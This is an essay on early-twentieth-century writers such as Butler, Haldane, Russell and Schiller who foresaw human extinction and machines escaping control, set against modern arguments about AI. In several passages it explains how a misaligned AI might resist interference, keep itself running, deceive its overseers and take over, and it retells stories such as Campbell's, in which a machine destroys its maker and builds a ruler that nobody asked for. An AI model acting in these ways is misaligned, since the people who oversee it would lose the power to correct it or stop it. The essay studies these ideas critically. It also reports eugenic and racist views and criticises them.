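# Early-twentieth-century philosophers on human extinction and machines beyond control, and what they anticipated

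## The writers, their books and what counts as anticipation

Between about 1900 and 1940, a number of philosophers, scientists and novelists, most of them British, wrote about the far future of humanity and how it might end. Some thought science would give people more power than they could handle. Others feared that machines would take over from their makers, and a few wanted humanity to deliberately replace itself with something better. Long-horizon writing here means work of this kind, fiction or non-fiction, that reasons about the human future over centuries or longer. Parts of it now read like early discussions of artificial intelligence, although the writers had no electronic computers and most did not expect any.

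### The writers

Bertrand Russell (1872–1970) and F. C. S. Schiller (1864–1937) were professional philosophers. Russell studied mathematics and then philosophy at Cambridge, and with A. N. Whitehead he wrote *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic. He was not a settled academic when he wrote about the future. Trinity College dismissed him in 1916 over his writings against the war, and he spent five months of 1918 in prison, also for opposing the war. The chronology in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bertrand Russell* lists no further university appointment until 1938. In between, he lived largely by writing and lecturing, stood twice for Parliament and opened a school.

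Schiller had the steadier career. According to the Aristotelian Society's *F. C. S. Schiller*, he took a first in Literae Humaniores (classics and philosophy) at Oxford and taught at Corpus Christi College there for more than thirty years. Before taking up that post, he spent four years at Cornell University and left without a doctorate, as the encyclopedia entry *Schiller, Ferdinand Canning Scott (1864–1937)* records; Oxford gave him a DSc in 1906. He was a pragmatist, meaning roughly that he judged ideas by their practical effects. He was also a founding member of the English Eugenics Society, which is relevant when reading his forecasts. Eugenics is the programme of improving a population by controlling who has children.

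Olaf Stapledon (1886–1950) and Karel Čapek (1890–1938) held doctorates in philosophy but became famous for their fiction. Stapledon studied history at Oxford, served in a Quaker-funded ambulance unit during the First World War, and received a PhD from the University of Liverpool in 1925 for a thesis on "Meaning". He then taught philosophy to adult students for many years, but Fantastic Writers and the Great War's *Olaf Stapledon* notes that he never had a full-time academic post. He published a book on ethics in 1929, a year before *Last and First Men*, the novel that made him famous. Čapek received his doctorate from Charles University in Prague in 1915, with a thesis on aesthetics, and earned his living as a journalist and playwright. His play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot".

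J. B. S. Haldane (1892–1964) and J. D. Bernal (1901–1971) were scientists. The title page of Haldane's *Daedalus or Science and the Future* (1924) lists him as Reader in Biochemistry at Cambridge, and he later helped put genetics on a mathematical footing. He had no degree in science, having read mathematics and then Greats, the same course as Schiller. Bernal was a committed Marxist and a crystallographer who used X-rays to work out how atoms are arranged in solids. Of the six writers, then, two were clearly philosophers and two more were philosophers only in a loose sense.

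### The To-day and To-morrow series

Russell, Schiller, Haldane and Bernal all wrote for one series of very small books, which began by accident, according to the literary historian Max Saunders's *Post-War Imagination and the Narrative of (Future) History* (2018). The editor C. K. Ogden was president of the Heretics, a Cambridge discussion society that began in 1909 in opposition to compulsory worship (Humanists UK, *The Cambridge Heretics*). Haldane read a paper to the society at Ogden's invitation on 4 February 1923. Ogden also advised the publisher Kegan Paul, and he arranged for the firm to print the paper that November as *Daedalus*. The book sold, Ogden asked his friends for companion volumes, and Russell, another of the Heretics, answered with *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924).

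In the Greek legend, Daedalus makes wings for himself and his son Icarus, who flies rashly and dies. Russell applied the story to whole populations. In his opening sentence he names Haldane's book and calls its picture of the future attractive. He then says that long experience of statesmen has made him sceptical, and that he fears science "will be used to promote the power of dominant groups". The dust jacket advertised *Icarus* as a companion to *Daedalus*, but *To-day and To-morrow*, in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, corrects this to "riposte".

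Haldane and Russell agreed a little more than their titles suggest. Haldane presents the case against science before its promise, and Russell leaves the future of biology out of *Icarus* partly because he thinks Haldane has already covered it so well. They disagreed mostly about politics and who would end up using the discoveries.

Saunders counts 110 volumes in the series, which closed in 1931. History News Network's *To-day and to-morrow* (2010) lists 103, with the caveat that some may be missing, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives 86. Saunders's figure is preferable because he wrote the standard history.

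The books fitted in a pocket and had about a hundred pages of large type. The 1924 London edition of Haldane's *Daedalus* has 93 pages and is 16 centimetres high. A volume cost two shillings and sixpence. According to History News Network, that was about the price of a cheap novel but five times what a Penguin paperback would cost a few years later, so the series never reached a mass readership.

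The series reached professional writers. Winston Churchill read Haldane's *Daedalus* (1923) and straight away wrote an essay called "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", according to Oxford University Press's *To-Day and To-Morrow*. James Joyce read twelve of the books, and T. S. Eliot reviewed some. Sales were good for essays of this kind. *Daedalus* reached at least an eighth London impression, and Russell's *Icarus* went through seven American printings between April 1924 and June 1925.

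Ogden's formula was for an author to describe the present state of a subject and then project its future, usually fifty to a hundred years ahead. Saunders calls the result "speculative non-fiction". Most of the volumes have nothing to do with extinction or machines, and their subjects include clothes, marriage, the theatre and swearing. Bernal's *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) was unusual even in this series for looking much further ahead than a century. Saunders's *The To-day and To-morrow Reader* (2025) reprints it in full, along with *Daedalus* and *Icarus*, but not Schiller's volume, *Tantalus, or the Future of Man* (1924).

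Stapledon and Čapek did not write for the series, but Ego Media's *The To-Day and To-Morrow Book Series, 1923–1931* reports that critics credit both *Daedalus* and Bernal's book with influencing Stapledon.

Darwin and the First World War influenced all six men. Evolution, which comes up even in the series' volume on clothes, had taught educated readers to think of humanity as one species among others, with a beginning and perhaps an end. Geology and physics were meanwhile extending the future in which that end might come. Haldane starts *Daedalus* with a battle of 1915 in which the shell-smoke looks like the real combatant and the men like its servants. German aircraft raided London about thirty times during the war, causing more than 2,500 casualties by Saunders's figures. In 1925 the military writer Basil Liddell Hart warned in his own volume that a future enemy could drop more bombs on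 the city in one day than had fallen in the whole war. Poison gas was also new, and Haldane, who had breathed chlorine in experiments, wrote a second volume arguing that it was less cruel than high explosive. Factories had adopted mass production, and Haldane wondered whether humanity was becoming like the worker who minds a machine and repeats one operation all day.

### The modern argument

Today's writers have terms for these worries that nobody had in 1924. One is "extinction risk", the chance that humanity dies out from any cause. Haldane described a case of it without using the term. At a dance in India, he and two other guests went outside to look at a new star, and he speculated that it might be an inhabited world whose people had blown it up in "a too successful experiment in induced radio-activity".

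Existential risk is broader than extinction risk, since it covers any event that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) counts lasting disempowerment of humanity and a collapse of civilisation too severe to recover from as existential risks. An existential catastrophe could therefore leave billions of people alive.

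A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that differ from what its makers wanted. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach that location, which had looked exactly like learning to collect the coin because the coin was always there.

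Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the systems they built. It is a different thing from misalignment, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. People might keep a misaligned system under control with enough safety measures. The danger lies in the combination, and the argument for taking it seriously, as these two publications present it, goes roughly like this:

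> Developers are building AI systems that can plan and act on their own. They cannot fully predict or control what goals a system picks up in training, so it may be misaligned. A capable system will have reason to gather resources, keep itself running and resist interference, because these help with almost any goal. If such a system can hide what it is doing, and people have given it access to important networks and infrastructure, they may be unable to regain control. Some experts think this could lead to human extinction.

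Each step has doubters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some experts think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies of traits such as deception and self-preservation, and concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. None of the studies showed convincingly that its results would carry over from the laboratory to ordinary use. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken, and Uuk and colleagues say that it does not refute the theoretical argument.

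People can also lose control more slowly, without any system resisting them. They hand over one decision after another, because the machines are good at making them or because competitors are doing the same, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to take back. Researchers call this passive loss of control. It overlaps with gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as they delegate tasks to machines. Uuk and colleagues leave passive loss of control out of their review, but it matters a good deal for the older texts, since an author in 1910 or 1925 could imagine dependence on machinery much more easily than a machine with hidden goals.

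### Three tests

Forerunners of the modern argument are easy to find if sharing its fear is enough to count. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) mentions *Frankenstein*, Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics and Samuel Butler's "Darwin Among the Machines" (1863) in a single sentence, as echoes of a long-standing fear that human creations will turn against their makers. Shelley's and Butler's works do share that fear, but they are unlikely to share an argument, because Mary Shelley's creature is a lonely individual whose maker abandons him and Butler was writing about the evolution of steam engines.

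An earlier text anticipates a later conclusion if it reaches that conclusion for similar reasons, whether or not it influenced anyone. Three questions help distinguish anticipation from resemblance and from influence.

1. Does the text reach the same conclusion as a modern argument?
2. Does it give the same reasons?
3. Is there evidence that later thinkers read it?

The question about reasons usually matters most in judging whether a writer anticipated a modern concern. Two writers can both predict that technology will destroy humanity, one because generals will use it and the other because software will disobey, and these dangers need very different remedies. The question about readers is separate from the other two, because a forgotten pamphlet can contain the whole modern argument, while a famous novel with no argument at all can shape how people talk about machines. Evidence that a later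 thinker read a book means something like a citation, a quotation or an unmistakable borrowing. Good sales are not enough, nor is the fact that the two writers moved in the same Cambridge circles.

A passage near the start of *Daedalus* shows that the questions can have different answers. Haldane asks whether Butler's "even more horrible vision" might be correct, in which man becomes "a mere parasite of machinery" and engines take over his activities one after another until they oust him "from the mastery of this planet".

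The conclusion is machine succession, in which machines replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, or at least as the masters of the Earth. That is close to the worst cases of loss of control, but Haldane mentions no machine whose aims differ from what its designer intended, so the passage does not anticipate the argument from misalignment. It comes nearer to gradual disempowerment, because the engines take over human activities one after another. Even so, he describes the mechanism in one clause, does not defend it, and is only asking a question, so calling this an anticipation would be generous.

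The passage proves that Haldane knew Butler's work, but it doesn't prove that anyone who later wrote about thinking machines got the idea from Haldane. Churchill certainly read *Daedalus*, but the essay he wrote in response was about war. When the computing pioneer Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might one day take control, he cited Butler's novel *Erewhon*, which is good evidence of Butler's influence but no evidence of Haldane's.

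## The argument that machines evolve and displace their makers

Haldane took his picture of man as a parasite on machinery from the English writer Samuel Butler (1835–1902), who farmed sheep in New Zealand as a young man. Butler read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived there in 1859. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, the *Press*, printed his letter "Darwin Among the Machines" (reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces*). The American botanist Asa Gray had compared inventions with evolving species in 1860, as Taylor and Dorin point out in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, but Butler asked what the comparison meant for the human race.

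He expanded the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a traveller who finds a country whose people have destroyed their machines. Three chapters present the treatise that persuaded them to do so.

### Butler's argument

Put together, the letter and the treatise run as follows.

1. Machines descend from earlier machines, with changes. The watch comes from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and all machinery comes from the lever. Machines also change much faster than animals do.
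2. People decide which kinds survive. Usefulness to man does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals.
3. People cannot choose freely, because anyone who uses inferior machines or stops improving them falls behind his competitors.
4. People are the machines' means of reproduction. Red clover needs the bumblebee to fertilise it, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system.
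5. The chosen improvements make machines more self-regulating. A steam engine already oils itself and controls its own speed, and in time self-regulation will do for machines what intellect does for people.
6. People come to depend on machines to stay alive. Steam has let the population grow so much that giving it up suddenly would be like doubling the number of people with no extra food.
7. So machines will gradually come to rule, and people will be to them what horses and dogs are to people.

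The outline of the argument comes from the 1863 letter, and the competition, the clover and the population argument come from the novel. No step requires a machine to hate anyone or to fight. According to the treatise, bondage will arrive "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches", and most people will accept any arrangement that brings them "better food and clothing at a cheaper rate". This is gradual disempowerment ending in machine succession, which would count as an existential catastrophe even though nobody dies of it.

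In 1863 Butler called for "war to the death" against every machine. He said that anyone who called this impossible proved that human servitude had already begun. This is a debating trick, because it counts any answer as support. The treatise is more moderate and calls for destroying only the inventions of the last three hundred years. The Erewhonians argue for several years over a mangle used by washerwomen, finally rule it dangerous, and set the limit at 271 years.

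In Butler's account, civil war is said to have halved the population. People who want to abolish machines need machines themselves to defeat those who own them. The enemies of machinery used every known improvement in the art of war, and several new weapons appeared during the fighting.

### Tame machines and independent ones

The treatise raises the objection that machines must always be man's inferiors, because they owe their existence to serving human wants and die out when they stop. The writer answers that machines "serve that they may rule". He argues that a servant can turn into a master by small steps, and that people could no longer survive without their machines.

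This answer replaces a claim about what machines are like with a claim about how much people need them, but people can need something without obeying it. A dairy farmer feeds the cows, calls the vet when they are ill, helps them give birth and would be ruined without them, yet the farmer still runs the farm. Finding out who rules would require seeing who gets their way when interests conflict, and the people in the treatise who welcome machine rule expect no such conflict.

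Buyers do favor engines that need less watching, because attendants must be paid. But they also avoid engines they cannot stop. The governor, which regulates a steam engine's speed, meets both demands because it replaces the man at the valve and holds the speed the engineer has set. A thousand years of such choices could produce machines that run entirely unattended and never do anything their owners dislike. Domestic animals, with which Darwin begins the *Origin*, are the best evidence about selection by human choice, and breeding mostly made them tame. Butler often mentions horses and dogs but does not conclude that human selection tends to produce tameness.

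Machines are less certain to stay tame when the buyer cannot see a fault, or when somebody else suffers from it. Butler comes close to this point in a footnote to the 1863 letter, where he remarks that human selection works faster than natural selection but is less sure, since "Man may make mistakes; in the long run nature never does so." He was explaining why machines have few useless leftover parts, but the remark would have served him better as a reply to the objection about servants.

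The treatise also argues that machines could develop minds. The writer describes a potato in a dark cellar sending its shoots towards the window and asks, "What is consciousness if this is not consciousness?" He reasons that either such mechanical actions already contain a little consciousness, in which case advanced machines contain some too, or conscious beings descended from things that had none, in which case conscious machines could likewise descend from unconscious ones. He adds that an engine driver is no freer than his engine, because he works for food and warmth and stops only where others have arranged for him to stop.

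All this makes conscious machines possible, but it gives no reason to expect them, let alone machines with purposes opposed to ours. Potatoes grow towards light because those that didn't left fewer descendants. A line of engines survives by selling, so if selection gave engines anything like an aim, it would be to get bought. That aim might sometimes be bad for customers, but it is very different from wanting to rule them.

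### Machines as limbs

Butler soon published the opposite view. In "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"), which the *Press* printed on 29 July 1865, he rejects the opinion of "a previous correspondent of this paper", Butler himself, who had treated machines as living rivals. Four weeks earlier a London paper, the *Reasoner*, had printed an enlarged version of the takeover argument.

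On the new view, machines are extra parts of the human body. An early ape picked up a stick, which helped it to stand upright and later served as a weapon and a lever. Man became a "vertebrate machinate mammal", which deliberately adds limbs to itself. An umbrella is an organ, a pocket-book holds part of the memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. People and their tools evolve as a unit, so there is no second species to take over.

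Treating machines as limbs also changes the danger. Butler suggests, half seriously, that the main varieties of mankind are now the rich and the poor, because a rich man can attach a steamship to himself and a poor man cannot. He jokes that the Rothschilds are the most astonishing organisms the world has seen. This division between rich and poor is closer to Russell's fear in *Icarus* that science will strengthen dominant groups than to any fear of machines. In *Erewhon*, a second writer presents the limb theory as the only serious reply to the treatise. He worries that machines will let the human body waste away, and he loses the debate.

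The limb theory fits steam engines better than the takeover theory does, because a machine that cannot outlast its owner is more like a limb than a rival. Butler had admitted in 1863 that if mankind disappeared, machines would be "as badly off or even worse" than people would be without their animals. The takeover theory becomes stronger only if machines start to make and improve other machines without human help.

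### Whether Butler was joking

Some reviewers of *Erewhon* thought the machine chapters made fun of Darwin. In the preface to the second edition, dated 9 June 1872, Butler denies this and expresses "the most profound admiration" for Darwin's theory. He hints that his real target was a book, which he refuses to name, that relied on "the specious misuse of analogy".

Samuel Butler had already told Darwin privately that the book he had in mind was "Butler's analogy" (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, Darwin Correspondence Project). The letter's editors identify this as Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), which compares God's government in the Bible with the order of nature to argue that God created both. In the same letter, Samuel Butler calls the takeover theory "obviously absurd" and says he first worked it out "for mere fun". He later put it in the novel to show how easily a clever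 person can defend nonsense.

So the evidence that he was joking is strong. In the letter, he denied that he was laughing at Darwin and also called his own theory absurd. One might discount the letter a little because he wanted to reassure a great man he seemed to have mocked, but the denial alone would have done that.

Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, take Butler more literally. They say he wrestled with his views all his life and by 1872 "feared" that machines would harm humanity. That seems too strong, because the fear belongs to an invented Erewhonian, whose countrymen the narrator describes as easily led. The same Erewhonian argues from evolution for three chapters, then says he would lose all self-respect if he believed his distant ancestors were not human. Taylor and Dorin also attribute to Butler the worry about bodily decline, which in the novel comes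 from the opposing writer.

Still, Butler took part of the subject seriously. In a 1901 preface, he says that the limb view led him to the theory of his later book *Life and Habit*, and he calls that theory "quite sound". If he believed either of his two accounts of machines, it was probably the limb account. His views do not settle whether the takeover argument is any good. He regarded it as a parody of bad analogies, and its weakest steps are the ones that rely on analogies with potatoes and dogs.

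### Machines that design machines

The Cambridge economist Alfred Marshall considered how machines might evolve if they no longer needed people to reproduce. In about 1867, before he took up economics, he described to a discussion club a machine that could learn through a system of wheels and bands and might also "make others like itself". The copies would vary slightly, and those best at supplying themselves with fuel would last longest. Natural selection would then be "in full operation".

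Butler's machines survive by pleasing people, but Marshall's survive by finding fuel, so selection would not favor tameness in them. Taylor and Dorin report that Marshall's paper remained unpublished until 1994, so the novelists of the 1920s could not have learned the idea from it.

S. Fowler Wright, a British novelist, wrote "Automata" for the American magazine *Weird Tales* in 1929. According to Taylor and Dorin's chapter *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, it was perhaps the first story in the American pulp magazines about evolving machines that reproduce. They come to design their own offspring and no longer need people to service them. The story has three episodes. A scientist warns the British Association that machines will take over human functions. Later, machines are everywhere and few people have children. At the end the last man alive is making a drawing, a job that machines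 cannot do because it needs imagination, and he earns a death sentence by failing to finish it properly. (Glenn (2022), in *Radium Age AI*, quotes the story at length and illustrates his article with AI-assisted pictures.)

Most of the takeover in "Automata" happens before the machines are independent. In the passages that Glenn prints, industrial workers disappear under "the pressure of economic law" and servants because of fashion, followed by crews, pilots and chauffeurs. Londoners accept a predicted hundred extra deaths to try out a one-way traffic system that might suit the machines. Here buyers are choosing machines that harm other people, which is the case where Butler's argument needed support. When people rebel, they lose to machines that other people still control, and "the men who fought beside them had shared their triumph". Wright says that only a war terrible enough to destroy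 the world's machinery could have saved humanity.

Wright's explanation of extinction is weaker. In his account, the human race dies out largely because it stops having children, and Glenn notes that Wright was a fierce critic of birth control. Readers who do not share that preoccupation have less reason to think that automation would end in extinction.

John W. Campbell, who became an influential science fiction editor, gave more attention to the design process. His story *The Last Evolution* (1932) is set in 2538, when thinking machines do all the necessary work and the human population has fallen from nearly ten billion to two million. Humans and machines get on well. Then invaders arrive from another star with a beam that kills every living thing but leaves machines unharmed. To stop them, the machines of Earth spend a day building F-1, a new kind of brain containing all of science. A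 human scientist gives it the crucial hint about a new source of energy. F-1 then builds a better machine, F-2, and burns out its own generators doing so.

F-2 could repair F-1 but decides this is "not worth it, my type is better", and breaks its maker down into atoms. It then builds a ruler machine that nobody in the scene has asked for. The machines eventually defeat the invaders, who have by then killed the human race. One speech near the end describes humanity as a parasite that Nature has removed because it "would hold back the machines". The narrator is an outdated machine, the last of its type, so in Campbell's future machines replace their own makers as readily as they replace people.

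Butler's machines improve over centuries through the small choices of thousands of owners. In Campbell's story, each machine designs the next within minutes, and the people present learn what the new machine is like only when it speaks, so nobody has time to select for tameness. Campbell still assumes that the machines stay friendly, because people originally built them to help. He doesn't explain why that trait would survive redesign, and the way F-2 treats F-1 suggests that it might not.

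He returned to the idea in "The Machine" (1935), in which a human-like race sets a thinking machine the task of making better versions of itself. The resulting machine looks after them so well that they decline, and it then leaves the planet for their own good. Taylor and Dorin call this story darker than the first, which is true of its portrayal of people, though the machine is even kinder.

### Rivals who cannot stop

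People might lose control of machines that design themselves, but that does not explain why they would keep building them when they could see the danger. Several writers of the 1920s and 1930s argued that competition with rivals would keep them from stopping. Guy Dent's novel *Emperor of the If* (1926) treats this idea humorously in a passage that Glenn reprints. Soldiers facing poison gas start to fight from inside gas-proof machines. The war to abolish gas uses so much of it that civilians have to move into machines too. At each stage, leaving the machines would be fatal. During the next war, "to end the war that was started to abolish poison gas", the machines begin to revolt.

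Garet Garrett wrote about trade. His *Ouroboros* (1926), a volume in the To-day and To-morrow series, is named after the snake that swallows its own tail. Its subtitle, *The Mechanical Extension of Mankind*, fits Butler's limb theory, and Garrett describes the machine as an artificial member added to the body. He also imagines a visitor from another planet telling car workers that they are only the "fathers of automobiles", which is close to Butler's point about the bumblebee.

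Garrett's main argument starts with a salesman who comes down his road in southern New Jersey, selling self-playing pianos on instalments to neighbours who are already in debt. He argues that factory goods are cheap only when made in large quantities, so manufacturers must make more than people want and then persuade them to want it, or factory workers lose their livelihoods. When advertising fails, governments use diplomacy and armies to open countries whose people are content with little to trade. Garrett says this makes peace fragile, and machines meant to save labour have created more of it.

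If Garrett is right, buyers' choices are a poor safeguard. Butler's opponents assumed that machines must suit human wants, but Garrett describes an industry that also creates those wants. He exaggerates how trapped people are, though. He admits that the industrial working day has fallen from ten or twelve hours to eight, but dismisses this by claiming, without figures, that farmers of the past worked less over a whole year. Shorter hours are one way people can benefit from machinery without buying more goods.

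Oswald Spengler, the German philosopher of history, argued in *Man and Technics* (1931) that no nation can give up machinery alone, because a country without industry cannot support an army, and other countries decide the fate of one without an army. He wrote that the machine was rebelling against its maker and forcing him to follow its course. This resembles Butler's view, but Spengler did not expect machines to succeed humans. He thought that modern technology belonged to Western civilisation and would die with it, partly because Europeans had taught their methods to peoples he regarded, in openly racial terms, as enemies. He advised staying at one's post like the Roman sentry at Pompeii. This fatalism goes well beyond what his argument about armies supports, since rivals who cannot safely disarm alone may still be able to agree to disarm together.

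### The evolutionary argument in 2023

Dan Hendrycks, an American AI safety researcher, restated much of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). AI systems vary, later ones inherit features of earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others, which is enough for selection to operate. Companies and armies compete, so they adopt the systems that do the most work with the least supervision. Hendrycks concludes that the successful systems will tend to be selfish, gain power and deceive people, and that humanity could lose control of its future.

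Butler had already described the competition and the slow handover. Hendrycks's important addition is that machines may deceive people. This weakens the objection that buyers will choose tame machines, because an AI system, unlike a steam engine, could behave well before it is sold and differently afterwards. Hendrycks also has better remedies than Butler's. He suggests designing the motives of AI systems carefully, restricting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

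The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that the development of AI is more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Developers can look ahead and select for obedience, so even fierce competition need not produce selfish systems. They accept that AI systems that "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, would be very dangerous. In effect, they defend Butler's view of the machine as a useful servant but make an exception for machines like Marshall's.

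Domestication works only if breeders can tell which trait they are selecting, and the trainers of the coin-collecting agent could not tell until they moved the coin.

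## The argument that power grows faster than wisdom

Butler and the novelists who followed him asked what machines might turn into, but the philosophers of the 1920s worried more about the people who would own them. They argued that science keeps giving people more power, that people do not grow wiser at the same rate, and that somebody will eventually use the new power to wreck civilisation or end the species. This argument applies even if machines never become intelligent, because people could misuse simpler machines such as bombers.

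### Whether morals can keep up

In *Daedalus*, Haldane raises the argument as an objection to his own hopes, writing that someone might compare man with science to "a baby armed with a box of matches". He thinks a universal protest could still stop research, because research is such a recent activity, but he doubts this will happen. He expects capitalists to protect scientists for the profits they bring, and competing nations to want the advantages of research even if they give up war. He concludes that power will keep growing and morals will have to adjust.

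Haldane thinks a large enough change in human power can make a good action bad, because he regards most virtues as matters of quantity, lying between two extremes. He argues that resignation in an epidemic was a religious virtue until people understood hygiene, and now deserves punishment. Patriotism did limited harm with old weapons, but with new ones it has become "a world-devouring conflagration." He concludes that no moral code can be permanent, and wants one that people recognize as provisional.

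Haldane offers some evidence that people's feelings do change. New uses of biology, he says, start as perversions and end as rituals. People would be disgusted to drink a cow's other secretions, yet they find milking natural and feel slightly uneasy only about doing it by electricity. The publisher of his *Daedalus or Science & the Future* advertised it with a remark by the churchman Dean Inge that some of its predictions would shock conventional morality, which on Haldane's theory is how acceptance usually begins. But the objection about matches concerns safety, and people can get used to something without being able to handle it safely.

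Haldane's direct answer to this argument draws on recent news. Idealists had called for an end to war for centuries without success. Then chemists such as Joseph Black and August Kekulé, and the aviation pioneer Samuel Langley, helped to make war so destructive that governments had to set up the League of Nations. Haldane concludes that applied science magnifies an injustice until ordinary people find it intolerable and end it. He thinks it may take another world war or two to convert the majority, but that nationalists will at least have no safe place behind the lines in the next one.

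This argument relies on learning from disaster, which is possible only if somebody survives. Haldane admits a fair chance that such a war would make world organisation impossible. Humanity would then have to wait a couple of thousand years for another opportunity, which he says is nothing to a geologist. That reply may work for the collapse of civilisation but not for extinction, since the inhabited world he imagines blowing itself up in his opening pages got no second opportunity. He also assumes that the people who find an injustice unbearable will have the power to end it, which Russell denied.

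### Better tools for worse purposes

*Icarus* is a more careful piece of argument than its jokes suggest. Put in order, Russell's steps are these.

1. Science has so far changed what people can do much more than what they want.
2. Human instincts suit a world in which power was hard to get. Wolves need a fierce appetite because food is scarce, and dogs, which inherited the appetite, overeat when they can. People inherited a taste for power and rivalry, and over-fighting is worse than overeating.
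3. Science makes large organisations both necessary and possible, and gives a few leaders control of them.
4. These organisations are mostly national, and their leaders care more about beating rivals than about getting rich.
5. So the people who hold power mostly have bad purposes at present.
6. Science helps them to achieve those purposes, so at present it does harm.
7. Unless people become kinder or one group comes to rule the world, rivalry will destroy civilisation.

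The move from the fifth step to the sixth is easy to accept, since a better tool used for a bad purpose usually makes things worse. The steps about organisation and rivalry need the most argument.

Ancient emperors had to leave their provinces to governors whom they could overrule only by civil war, and ambassadors made their own decisions until the telegraph arrived. Now, Russell says, a government can send an order at once and send troops by rail if anyone disobeys, while the press and the schools make opinion uniform. He proposes measuring the intensity of organisation for one person as the proportion of his acts that are determined by a group's orders or advice. A community's intensity is the average over its members. A railwayman scores high during working hours, and even when he strikes he is following his union.

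The measure is crude, because it gives the same weight to joining an army as to taking a doctor's advice. Russell objects to wanting either no organisation or as much as possible, which he compares to setting a room's temperature at absolute zero or at the melting point of iron. He thinks an industrial world needs more organisation than it has, and that the trouble lies in its purpose. Elections do little to correct that purpose, because leaders control the publicity. Shareholders in a railway company also have a formal vote, but the directors ignore them.

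He uses football to explain why rivals do not combine. Two teams could score far more often if they took turns kicking the ball into both goals, but nobody wants this because the object is to win. Two oil companies could likewise make more money by merging, but their owners are already too rich to care about the extra money. Nationalism gives each side supporters, who seldom know what they are supporting.

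Football is an awkward example for Russell because it suggests that rules and a referee can make rivalry fairly harmless without reducing anyone's wish to win. He also thought the League of Nations would fail until industries divided up markets and raw materials by agreement. Steelmakers in Germany, France, Belgium and Luxembourg formed a cartel in 1926 and did not prevent the next war, though one industry is only a limited test of his idea.

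His fifth step is the weakest. When Russell says that the purposes of the powerful are "in the main evil", he is thinking chiefly of war and preparations for it. Some of the evidence against him is in Haldane's book, where Haldane writes that the infant death rate in every British slum was less than a third of that in medieval royal families. Russell himself counts sanitation among the achievements of science. His 1924 claim that science was doing more harm than good was therefore too strong. He needed only the weaker claim that a few bad decisions with the new weapons might cancel all the gains.

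The most original part of *Icarus* concerns control over human nature. Physiologists were learning how the endocrine glands affect mood, and Russell expected governments to use the discovery. They could give the children of the powerful a disposition to command and the children of workers a disposition to obey. The only difficulty he saw was making people both obedient at home and ferocious towards foreigners, and he was sure that official scientists could manage it. He added that any reliable way of controlling emotion, whether or not it involved glands, would give rulers the same power, "but there is no reason to suppose that they will have more sense".

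The same discovery could in principle save everyone, if a secret society of physiologists kidnapped all the world's rulers on one day and injected them with a substance that made them benevolent. But people who lack kindness have no motive to produce it, even when they know how, so the physiologists would first have to inject themselves. Otherwise they would prefer to earn titles by injecting recruits with a substance that made them ferocious.

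### Changing human nature

F. C. S. Schiller joined the exchange later in 1924 with *Tantalus or The Future of Man* (Schiller, 1924). He describes a dream in which he meets Tantalus, who in Greek legend can never reach the fruit above his head. In the dream, Tantalus does reach the fruit, which grows on the Tree of Knowledge. One fruit bursts and covers him in blood-red juice, another gives off a heavy yellow-green vapour, and each time he falls senseless, gets up and tries again.

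Schiller begins by playing down the crisis, saying that humanity has always known enough both to destroy itself and to avoid doing so. It is hard to believe that people with clubs and spears could have destroyed humanity, and Schiller soon gives a reason to think the present is different. He argues that people stopped evolving about thirty thousand years ago but kept gaining power, because speech and writing pass on knowledge from one generation to the next, though not better morals. He describes modern man as a "palæolithic savage" in modern clothes, or a Yahoo, after the brutish humans in *Gulliver's Travels*. Man's fighting instinct did little damage while his weapons were poor.

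Schiller got some of the biology wrong. He gives the Cro-Magnon people of Ice Age Europe an average height of six feet three, several inches above later estimates. These errors don't undermine his main contrast, since knowledge certainly accumulates faster than bodies evolve. It is less clear that morals can improve only as bodies evolve. Laws and customs also pass from one generation to the next, and Schiller himself says that life in crowded cities has made people a little tamer. But he argues that the savage reappears as soon as something upsets the social order, and he offers the war and the Russian Revolution as proof.

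His remedy was eugenics. He argued that able people rise in society and then have few children, so each generation loses half the inherited ability of its highest classes. He expected humanity to decline, even without another war, in "an overwhelming flood of feeble-mindedness". He briefly considered trying Christian ethics but noted that the churches would object, so he proposed that the better types should have more children and the worse types fewer.

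Schiller's eugenics would not solve the problem he describes. He complains that people are cruel and impulsive, but he wants to breed for intelligence, health and energy, which would make a Yahoo more dangerous. He also treats social class as a guide to inherited ability, although poor families had worse food and schooling. He predicted decline, but average scores on intelligence tests rose in industrial countries through most of the twentieth century. He admits that eugenics is slow and that "sheer destruction may overtake us" first, and he puts some hope in psychology as a quicker method.

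Russell had already warned that officials would control any such scheme. They would begin by sterilising people with severe mental disabilities, then treat opposition to the government as proof of imbecility. Schiller answered that this could happen only if officials introduced eugenics quietly from above. He argued that a scheme with educated public support would proceed by experiment, and people would notice their mistakes in time to correct them. Events went much closer to Russell's forecast, and the mistakes could not be corrected for the victims. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 under a 1933 law, using propaganda to win public support. Russell's record on race is also poor. In *Icarus*, he says that African mercenaries may exterminate the white races, and he wants a world government to limit the births of "subject races".

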